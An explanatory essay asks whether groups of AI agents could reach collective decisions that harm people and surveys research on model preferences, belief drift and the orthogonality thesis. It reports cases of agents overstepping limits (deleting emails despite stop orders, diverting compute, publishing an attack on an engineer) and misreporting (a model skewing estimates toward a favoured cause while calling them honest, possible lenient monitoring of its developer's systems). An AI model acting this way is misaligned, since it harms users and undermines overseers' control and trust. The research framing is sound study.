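# Could capable AI agents that gather facts and form opinions make collective decisions that harm people?

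## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions and see their results. Companies run such agents in large numbers, and many of them can exchange messages. One argument about catastrophic risk starts from these facts and, in its popular form, says roughly that AI systems will read most of what people have written, learn how people treat animals, the climate and one another, agree among themselves that humanity is a problem, and then do something about it.

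Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models that read about morality could take its ideas to extremes and decide that it is right to exterminate humanity because people eat animals or have driven some species to extinction. He offered this as one of several possibilities, and he does not think first principles show that such an outcome is probable. The press has been less careful. In *'We Are the New Gods'*, Small (2026) described the bots of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "plotting against humans". Dong-Ilbo later reported in *The illusion and risks of AI autonomy* (2026) that people posing as bots had written many of the posts.

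In this form the argument is hard to test, because it runs several claims together. Taken apart, it has six premises:

1. Agents gather information about the world.
2. They form opinions from that information.
3. The opinions of many agents converge, or some procedure combines them.
4. The group acts on the result.
5. The action harms people.
6. People cannot stop or reverse it in time.

Here, an opinion is a stance that an agent states or acts on, whether a belief about facts or a judgement of what is better. The word does not imply consciousness. A collective decision is a course of action that many agents take because of one another's messages or choices, with or without a vote. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" makes machines sound like people, which suits headlines and hides the issues that matter. The same objection could be made to "opinion"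 and "decision". But the economist Alex Tabarrok, in an argument reprinted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Welcome to Moltbook* (2026), holds that for many questions it makes no difference whether AI systems really have wants, so long as they act as if they do. The six premises require only that agents act this way. If an agent deletes a database because its notes describe the database as dangerous, the data are lost whether or not the agent felt anything.

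A catastrophe of this kind requires all six premises to hold, so its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each p is the probability that a premise holds given that the earlier ones do. If each probability is 90%, the product is 53%. At 80% it is 26%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the calculation mostly shows how much modest differences in judgement about each premise change the result.

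The product can also understate the risk. A single agent with enough access could do grave damage without persuading any other agent, so that path does not depend on the third premise. More than one group could also complete the chain. If each of a thousand groups had a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing it, and those chances were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%, though the chances may well not be independent for groups that run on the same model.

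The first five premises can come true on a small scale, and people recover. Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recounts a case with only one agent. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk and ignore her orders to stop. She ended it by doing the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. The sixth premise separates an accident like hers from a catastrophe, and experts disagree about it. Ayham Boucher of Cornell University told CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) that a team of human specialists needs time to assemble and plan, whereas agents could settle on a plan very quickly. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND thinks the capabilities of groups of agents already exceed people's ability to monitor them. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, expects people to keep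 control, with rules on who gets access.

### What an agent consists of

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and after release they stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

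A model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents it has received and its own earlier output. A context has a maximum length, and a new task usually starts with a fresh one. An agent's memory is mostly files outside the context that it can write to and read later. Tools are programs, such as a web search, a command line or an email account, that the model calls by writing a request in a set format.

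Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model writes a request to read the server's log, and the surrounding program fetches the log and pastes it into the context. The model then writes a command that restarts some process, and the next result shows whether the site has sped up. No person has to watch between these steps. Krueger says an agent differs from a chatbot, which answers when someone types, because it takes actions on its own. He thinks an agent could do anything a person could do on a computer. In a 2025 essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues are more restrained about what agents could manage at that time (calendars, flights, literature reviews), but they stress that agents can work for long stretches without human intervention, and with other agents.

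This design bears on the first two premises. A fact that an agent learns while working enters its context, and perhaps its notes, but does not change its weights. The popular picture of a machine that slowly turns against humanity as it reads therefore poorly fits present systems. What an agent concludes from a document disappears with the context unless the agent writes it down or sends it to another agent, or the developer later trains a model on the record.

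Because a model's weights do not change in use, any number of machines can hold the same weights, and one machine can serve many contexts at once. Each running copy, with its own context and task, is an instance. Training a model takes so much hardware that the same hardware can later run a great many instances. Amodei estimates that there could be millions of instances of the "powerful AI" he expects within a few years, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, on unrelated tasks or together. Groups today are smaller. CBS News reported that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, in the summer of 2026.

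Instances of one model share everything that training put into the weights, including errors. Their outputs can differ because their contexts differ and because the program picks fragments of text partly at random. If a thousand instances read the same misleading page, they may reach the same wrong conclusion without communicating. This is correlated error rather than a collective decision, because no agent influenced another.

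Agents also influence one another through the context, where a message from another agent arrives as text, just as a web page does. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, provides for one instance to direct others as subagents. The directing instance gives the instructions and should treat what the subagents send back as information, not as orders, so one instance combines the findings of many. Agents can also come to agree with nobody in charge. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw one another's choices between two meaningless options and tended to converge on the same one, though they had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. Giordano De Marzo, one of the researchers, claimed only that "a basic ingredient is in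 place". The agents had no complex task, and nothing depended on what they chose.

### Wanting harm, accepting it, and causing it by mistake

Amodei describes agents that condemn humanity for eating meat and aim to kill people for it. Because the deaths are their goal, a plan that spared people would fail.

Much of the older writing on AI risk deals instead with harm that an AI causes while pursuing some other aim. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, gave two examples in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). In the first, a system that needs more computing power for its task turns most of the planet into computers, which destroys humanity. In the second, a system told to fix climate change designs a virus that kills a large part of the population, because people are the main obstacle to fixing it. Killing people is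 a side effect in the first example and a means in the second, but it is not the final goal in either. Both examples involve a single AI, though a group could reason in the same way.

*Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* (UA.News, 2026), relaying a CNBC report, describes a milder case with actual groups, in a simulation by Anthropic and the MATS Program. Single agents and teams of agents proposed ways to run an intensive-care unit. The single agents mostly tried to reduce the share of sepsis cases the unit missed. The teams produced most of the plans with the lowest cost per patient, but those plans got the worst ethical ratings because they missed so many cases. Some agents refused on ethical grounds to help prepare proposals. Others could then stop messaging them and carry on with whoever was willing, leaving the objectors with no influence on the result.

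A group can also harm people because it has its facts wrong. Boulanin and colleagues imagine agents that run a laboratory experiment with dangerous pathogens and let one escape because they fail to coordinate on how to uphold the biosafety standards. The pathogen could also escape if the agents coordinated perfectly but all wrongly believed that a certain filter stops it. Amodei suggests that models might conclude that they are inside a video game which they win by defeating all other players.

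Most cases can be sorted by what would have led the group to spare people. If it would have stopped on learning that people would suffer, the harm was a mistake. If it would have spared them only if doing so didn't set back its aim, the harm was a side effect or a means to something else. If it would have gone ahead even then, it wanted the harm. This matters because the popular form of the worry treats learning as the cause of the danger, yet learning corrects mistakes. When the harm is a side effect or a means, better information helps the group plan but does not by itself make it give people more weight. Whether learning could make agents want to harm people, or stop wanting to, depends on how far a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. The orthogonality thesis holds that they are almost entirely independent.

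Anthropic's constitution similarly attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour in single models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. In a group, members may each have acceptable values and sound knowledge and still arrive together at a bad plan, which this list does not cover.

### Neighbouring arguments

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, has made the most direct case about groups of agents. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence. In a Guardian article, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026), he argued that systems which seem safe when tested in isolation may behave dangerously once they connect to an internet full of other agents. He said no laboratory can reproduce the conditions agents will work in, because ideas and trends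 keep arising in social settings. His three examples of rogue behaviour in *Rogue AI is already here* each involve only one agent: the deleted emails, a published attack on a software engineer who had rejected an agent's code, and computing power diverted to mine cryptocurrency. They support the claim that agents sometimes act against their users' wishes, but they aren't evidence about whether agents come to agree with one another.

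Bengio's argument is mostly about one system. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match human intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far more than anyone could. If such a system pursued its own goals, and those goals did not strictly include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio concedes that this harm is not certain, but answers that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough. He has since used stronger language. Boston Global Forum's *Are we ready to hand AI agents the keys?* (2025) quotes him as saying that continuing to build agentic systems is playing "Russian roulette with humanity".

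The argument about a single superintelligence assumes an extraordinarily capable mind but doesn't depend on agreement between agents. Less capable agents are enough for the argument about groups if they are numerous and fast, but anyone making it must explain how the agents come to act together. Tabarrok expects superintelligence itself to be a network of this kind rather than a single machine. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that a collection of aligned agents does not necessarily make an aligned collective, so developers cannot establish that a group is safe by checking its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that other surveys of AI risk deal mainly with individual systems.

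The two arguments are harder to distinguish when all the agents are instances of one model. Krueger compared a swarm of agents to a beehive, which might be "better viewed as having one single mind". To the extent that he is right, the third premise needs almost no support, and the case becomes more like Bengio's. But the premise does need an argument insofar as instances with different tasks and contexts diverge.

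Competition among AI systems can also do harm that no agent or group decided on. In the flash crash of 2010, which Boulanin and colleagues cite, trading algorithms reacted to one another and helped to cause a fifteen-minute fall in the United States stock market that cost about a trillion dollars. Bariach and Law tell a story in which the harm develops more slowly. A hundred fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that sail on come home with the catch. Fewer boats will turn back next time, even though the captains never agreed to ignore the whales.

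Katja Grace and two co-authors set out the general argument in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024). Competition can force every party to act against its own interests. For example, a firm that gives up a harmful pesticide may lose its customers to one that keeps using it. Advanced AI may increase that pressure. Grace and her co-authors also raise two objections. They know of no case in which such a dynamic has led to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and AI might ease some of these conflicts, for instance by giving rivals in an arms race better information about who is ahead.

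*The AI risk repository* (2024) distinguishes conflict, collusion and emergent agency. Conflict is harmful competition between agents whose goals differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents, and emergent agency is the appearance of new goals or abilities at the level of the group. A harmful collective decision falls under collusion or emergent agency. Real events will not always fit these categories neatly, because agents that begin by copying a successful rival can end up with a common policy. In a harmful collective decision, the agents adopt a shared course of action, and carrying it out causes the harm.

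## Do AI agents form opinions, and do new facts change them?

The second premise is that agents form opinions from the information they gather. This is easy to accept in a weak sense, because an agent can be asked for its view and will answer. But a single answer is little evidence that the agent holds that view, because a second run may produce the opposite.

A belief has to be stable. An agent that believes a certain filter stops a pathogen should say so regardless of the question's wording or the order of the options, and its answers to related questions should be consistent with that belief. A preference that guides action has to affect what the agent does even when nobody is asking about preferences. The agent would work harder, choose another tool or give different advice depending on which outcome would result.

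AI agents' opinions can lead to harmful collective decisions only if those opinions guide what the agents do. A model that ranks elephants above people in a questionnaire but never acts on the ranking harms nobody. An agent may also act on a preference that it denies when asked. Questionnaires therefore can't show whether opinions guide action, but the most detailed evidence starts with them.

### Choosing between two outcomes

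Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the trivial, such as receiving a kayak, to the grave, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, so the result for each pair was how often the model chose each one. They tested 23 models, the newest from 2024.

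They then fitted a random-utility model to the frequencies. It gives each outcome a score that varies somewhat from one occasion to the next. The score of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², the score of y follows its own curve independently, and the language model picks whichever score is higher at that moment. It follows that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

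where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A wide gap between the means makes the choice nearly certain, and large variances pull it towards a coin toss.

Suppose the mean scores are 1.5 for a 10% fall in world poverty, 0.5 for a kayak and −0.5 for a gift of $10, each with a variance of 0.5. The square root in the formula is then 1. The formula predicts that a language model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak in Φ(1), or 84%, of trials, and the kayak over the $10 equally often. It also predicts that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the $10 in Φ(2), or 98%, of trials. If the model chose the $10 half the time in that last pair, no set of scores could fit all three frequencies. Researchers can hold back some of a model's choices, fit the scores to the rest and see how many of the held-back choices the scores predict. If the scores predict most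 of them, one ranking with some noise describes the model's choices well, which Mazeika and colleagues call coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more coherent preferences. For the largest models, the probability that a random triple of options formed a cycle (x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x) was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their own top-scoring option more than 60% of the time. This is well above chance, but the scores still leave many answers unexplained.

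The more capable two models were, the more their lists of scores also resembled each other, even when the models came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models were trained on much the same text, though they did not test this. If they are right, agents from rival companies may lean the same way on a question before they exchange any messages, and a poll of such agents would contain far fewer independent judgements than votes.

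### What the models appeared to value

To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about varying quantities of each, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, and fitted a utility curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Amounts of two goods with equal utility are worth the same to the model. By this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people.

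A ratio of ten can come from a slight preference between nationalities in a model that responds too weakly to the number of lives. If two curves have the same slope a and differ in height by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With d = 0.46, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.6, while a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 10. A ratio that arose this way would still be a serious defect in a system that allocates medical aid, but it is different from a settled judgement that an American is worth a tenth of a Japanese person.

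Some other results are more reassuring. Larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. They moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power by other means, and this preference did not change with model size. However, larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own values had changed a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models resist such changes.

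### Wording, order and the middle option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that questionnaires reveal settled opinions in AI models. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, varying only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. In a second test, models judged pairs of job-application letters that conveyed contrasting cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

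Khan and colleagues then retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding about lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. They conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked.

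*Utility Engineering* partly answers this. When a model has no preference between two outcomes, it often picks "A" every time, whichever outcome has that label. GPT-4o did this when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the habit of picking "A" into a tie. If GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities, its forced choices should also have averaged out to ties, but they didn't in either team's experiment. The two findings are compatible, because GPT-4o favors some nationalities when it has to choose but reports that they are equal when it has that option. Most tasks never force such a choice, but an agent would have to make one if it were deciding who gets the last available ambulance.

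Mazeika and colleagues also found that the rankings given by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed across seven languages, misspelt prompts and different option labels. The disagreement may come partly from the subject matter, since choosing between saving a child and receiving a kayak is easier than rating the cultural tone of a cover letter. Khan and colleagues say that stable preferences may exist in particular circumstances, and that their results do not invalidate this kind of assessment in principle.

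Newer models give similar forced-choice results. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted scores to the choices of seven more recent models, and the scores predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. A post about the experiment, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, reports that most rankings were sensible. For example, the models ranked more lives above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. The odd rankings also reappeared. The models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

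In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue against the idea that a language model has a single ranking of its options. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the victims in a driverless-car dilemma. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. Such cycles remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed, and they were too frequent to be explained by any single ranking with independent noise.

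Their explanation resembles a paradox of voting. If three voters rank three candidates as x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Similarly, a model may draw each answer from one of several consistent rankings learned from millions of human writers. On the driverless-car dilemma, the number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These models are fairly small, so the result need not conflict with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest ones. To the extent that the explanation holds for agents, two instances of one model with identical instructions could start from different rankings, so a thousand copies would not automatically share one opinion.

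### Do the rankings guide action?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told the model that it was in a competition and that, if its text won, a sponsor would fund a named outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from terminal illness. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in another. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcome.

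The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply asked to try hard, their texts won 76.8% of comparisons against texts written without that request, so the models could write better and the judges could tell the difference. Neither a wider gap between the two outcomes' scores nor letting the models reason before they wrote an essay changed the result.

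Consequences did have an effect in one condition. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written with no cause at stake. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the models' own rankings. Cost kept them from testing the most capable models of the time.

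Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute had studied the same question a few months earlier in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They point out that a model cannot strategically pursue a bad goal unless its preferences influence what it does. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the team found that a model's preferences predicted which charities it recommended and what it refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well it performed tasks.

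In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that values do affect conduct. They asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user had a bet on the answer. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause and a higher one to a bad cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million. It then revised its assumptions to get 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while the summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

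Other tests by Betley and colleagues are closer to ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower chance of the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the company was OpenAI. Coding agents grading texts that all came from one model gave higher marks to those labelled as coming from a more capable model. In an exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues say that many of the effects are small and that they tested no high-stakes tasks.

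These findings fit together if a model's values influence its judgements more easily than its effort. A model can change a very uncertain estimate a lot without any extra work, and it is hard to show that the new estimate is wrong, whereas writing a better essay takes more skill throughout. Even a slight bias in judgement could do harm in some roles. Betley and colleagues give the example of a model that monitors other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and is lenient towards those from its own developer.

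Questionnaires can also make a model look kinder than it acts. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave less weight to the other player's payoff and to the environment in strategic games than in their answers on standard preference tests. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve System, found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but shifted towards the largest payoff when the researchers hid the social setting. An agent that handles data about people only as rows in a spreadsheet may therefore treat them less considerately than its answers about people suggest.

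### How reading and argument change an agent

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much an agent's beliefs change when new information enters its context. They asked a model for its position, gave it something to do, and then asked the same question again with the record of the activity still in its context. They also gave it tasks in which each available tool implied a position, much as booking a table at a vegan restaurant implies a view on veganism, and recorded which tool it picked before and after the activity.

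Some of the models talked for up to ten rounds with another model that held the opposite view on a moral dilemma or on whether to answer a risky request. In the debates both models argued their side, while in the persuasion trials one tried to convert the other. In other tests, the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or searched for material on a political topic themselves, then answered survey questions about issues such as gun control and abortion. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, then the percentage of tool choices that did.

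| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
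| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Arguments from another model changed most models' opinions much more than reading did, which is relevant to how opinions spread through a group. But the conversations covered questions on which models tend to disagree, so GPT-5's 54.7% doesn't measure how easily it would give up a view that nearly all models share. Some of the smallest figures, such as GPT-5's 1.7% after research, could be ordinary variation between runs.

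A model's stated position and its behavior can change at different rates. In debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its choice of tools, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice of tools more often. In the persuasion trials, stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation went on. A developer who only asks an agent for its views could therefore miss a change in its behavior.

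### Evidence or mere exposure

An agent that follows the evidence should change its opinion more for a good reason than for a bad one. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after reading a text equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of seeing that text if the claim is true and divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For example, an agent might start at even odds that a fault exists. If a careful inspector would report the fault with a probability of 0.9 if it exists and 0.3 if it doesn't, the report triples the odds and raises the probability to 75%. If a paid advocate would argue that the fault exists with a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.8 if it doesn't, the argument should raise the probability only to 53%. An agent that changes its opinion equally in both cases is responding to having read the claim, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

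In the reading experiment, the models' stated positions consistently moved toward the politics of the book they read, whether conservative or progressive. The conservative shift was larger, probably because the models started out progressive and had more room to move that way. A reader who weighed evidence might also be swayed by a good book, but would discount much of it if they knew the author was partisan.

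Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a text's facts from that of its general outlook. For each of ten survey questions, they blanked out the sentences closest to it in meaning, and in other runs they supplied only those sentences. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading whole conservative texts, and also in 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing causes most of the change. But the model also changed its position in 90% of cases when it read only the 200 relevant sentences, so the passages on the topic could produce the shift as well. Each figure rests on about thirty combinations of text and question, and similarity of meaning doesn't reliably identify the sentences that make the argument.

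The length of the text a model reads does not seem to change its opinions by itself. Mazeika and colleagues put their preference questions after long stretches of software-engineering material, and the rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version barely changed. Opinions apparently shift when a model reads text with a point of view on a related subject. These results suggest that models change their political opinions because of exposure to such text rather than the evidence in it. However, questions about abortion or gun control have no agreed answer, so researchers can't check whether a model moved closer to the truth. A better test would use factual claims from sources whose reliability is known and varies.

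An agent that spends a day reading about factory farms might well end it with a harsher opinion of humanity and make some choices accordingly. Reading about medicine or disaster relief would probably change an agent's opinion in a different way, so reading alone gives no reason to expect all agents to reach the same conclusion.

Geng and colleagues measured the shifts immediately after each activity, so their results don't show whether the shifts last. If an agent records its new view in its memory files, the note may include the conclusion but not the text that led to it. A later instance that reads "this supplier is dishonest" then has no record of whether the judgement came from an audit or from a competitor's website. If that instance repeats the claim in its own notes, the claim may look better supported than it is.

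Retraining has a more lasting effect, and Mazeika and colleagues used it to replace a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from United States census data, then trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 of the assembly's choices between outcomes. On choices the model had not seen in training, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias shrank.

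## Would better-informed agents want what is good for people?

Any agent that reads widely will learn that people have cleared forests, warmed the climate and wiped out species. A familiar argument draws an alarming conclusion from this:

1. People damage the planet.
2. A well-informed AI will know that people damage the planet.
3. Therefore, a well-informed AI will act against people.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An insurance analyst and a climate activist may know the same facts about emissions and still act differently, one setting premiums and the other blocking a road. The argument also needs a premise about values, that the AI cares more about the state of the planet than about the people its actions would hurt. And it needs a factual premise, that acting against people would protect the planet better than the alternatives. An agent that cared about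 both the planet and people would probably try alternatives such as cleaner power stations first.

Some versions of the argument do specify a value that would lead agents to harm people. Amodei imagines models that learn from moral writing that killing animals is gravely wrong, then take that idea to an extreme. In that case, the danger comes from the value and how the models apply it. A model with other values could read the same books without concluding that it should harm people.

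### Facts and choices

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described the gap between facts and values in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He complained that writers on morality would reason about what is the case, then move without notice to what ought to be, never explaining how an "ought" could follow from statements of such a different kind.

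Hume also held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. People can use it to learn that something they would want exists, or to work out how to get it. Someone who mistakes an unpleasant fruit for a delicious one, or tries to get a delicious one the wrong way, has made an error that better information would correct. But the wish for delicious fruit is neither true nor false, so no fact can refute it.

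Suppose two agents advise a council on whether to drain a marsh. Both believe that draining it would prevent 100 cases of malaria a year and destroy two species of frog that live nowhere else. Both count each case prevented as 1 point. The first agent gives the survival of each species 30 points, so it scores draining at 100 − 60 = +40 and recommends it. The second gives each species 80 points, so it scores draining at 100 − 160 = −60 and recommends leaving the marsh alone.

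A better study shows that draining would prevent 120 cases. Both agents learn from it, and their scores rise to +60 and −40, but neither changes its advice. If a survey then finds both frog species thriving in a protected valley elsewhere, nothing is lost by draining and the agents agree. Information can therefore end a disagreement by removing the trade-off, but while the trade-off remains, no study of frogs or malaria can establish what w should be.

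Hume's point is about logic, so a text can still change an agent's values even if the facts in it don't justify the change. In the reading experiments by Geng and colleagues, models moved toward the politics of whatever book they had just read.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim about machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes doesn't determine its position on the other.

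Bostrom's argument depends largely on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve any end. For example, software that finds the fastest route works equally well for a driver rushing to a hospital and one fleeing a bank robbery.

Bostrom also warns against assuming that an AI would have human motives. Evolution made animals care about food, injury and offspring, and gave social species motives such as loyalty and concern for reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. In 2012, Bostrom thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values. This is less clear for language models, because developers train them on human writing and have no simple way to give them a single, well-defined goal.

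Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would support Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them. A very intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

The "almost" in the thesis allows for several exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals. A system has a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, and that connection takes processing power. A mind that could alter itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

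Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from a richer sense of rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom allows that moral facts may exist, and even that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. His thesis still holds if a superb planner can lack whatever it takes to understand them.

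Bostrom's thesis is hard to refute partly because of how he defines intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about which goals to pursue can accept everything he claims about planning and still expect a truly intelligent machine to have better aims.

### If there are moral truths

Mathematicians who start with different hunches come to accept the same proofs. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if morality resembles mathematics in this way, a more intelligent agent should get more of it right, and an AI would follow the moral truth whether or not its designers wanted it to. The paper says there is a "decent chance" that people and AI would then agree on moral values. Bostrom had granted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of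 thinking.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, set out what the argument requires:

- **Moral realism:** some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants.
- **Access:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover which claims those are. (Häggström calls this cognitivism, a word that philosophers more often use for the view that moral claims can be true or false.)
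- **Internalism:** any such agent that knows the moral truth will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, an AI that set out to make paperclips would come to see that killing people to make them is wrong, and would stop. Greater intelligence would then improve an agent's goals as well as its plans.

Hume would reject moral realism. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find motives, passions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. You find the vice only when you notice your own disapproval. A realist can answer that nobody finds the number seven by inspecting objects either, yet there are truths about it. Philosophers remain divided, and Häggström himself is sceptical of realism.

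Even if there are moral truths, it is doubtful that AI agents could discover them, because no one can test a moral theory the way an engineer can test a theory of bridges by building one. A more capable system might instead become better at defending whatever moral view its training gave it.

As for internalism, Hume wrote that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." People often do what they believe is wrong. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both moral insight and the motivation to follow it, so he could attribute such lapses to imperfect reason. But a language model learns to predict what a moral philosopher would write because its training data include moral philosophy. That skill would improve its predictions even if it had no influence on what the model did as an agent.

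Häggström concludes that the possibility of moral truth lowers the risk from superintelligent AI without removing it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%.

### Can an agent be clever enough to be dangerous and never question its goal?

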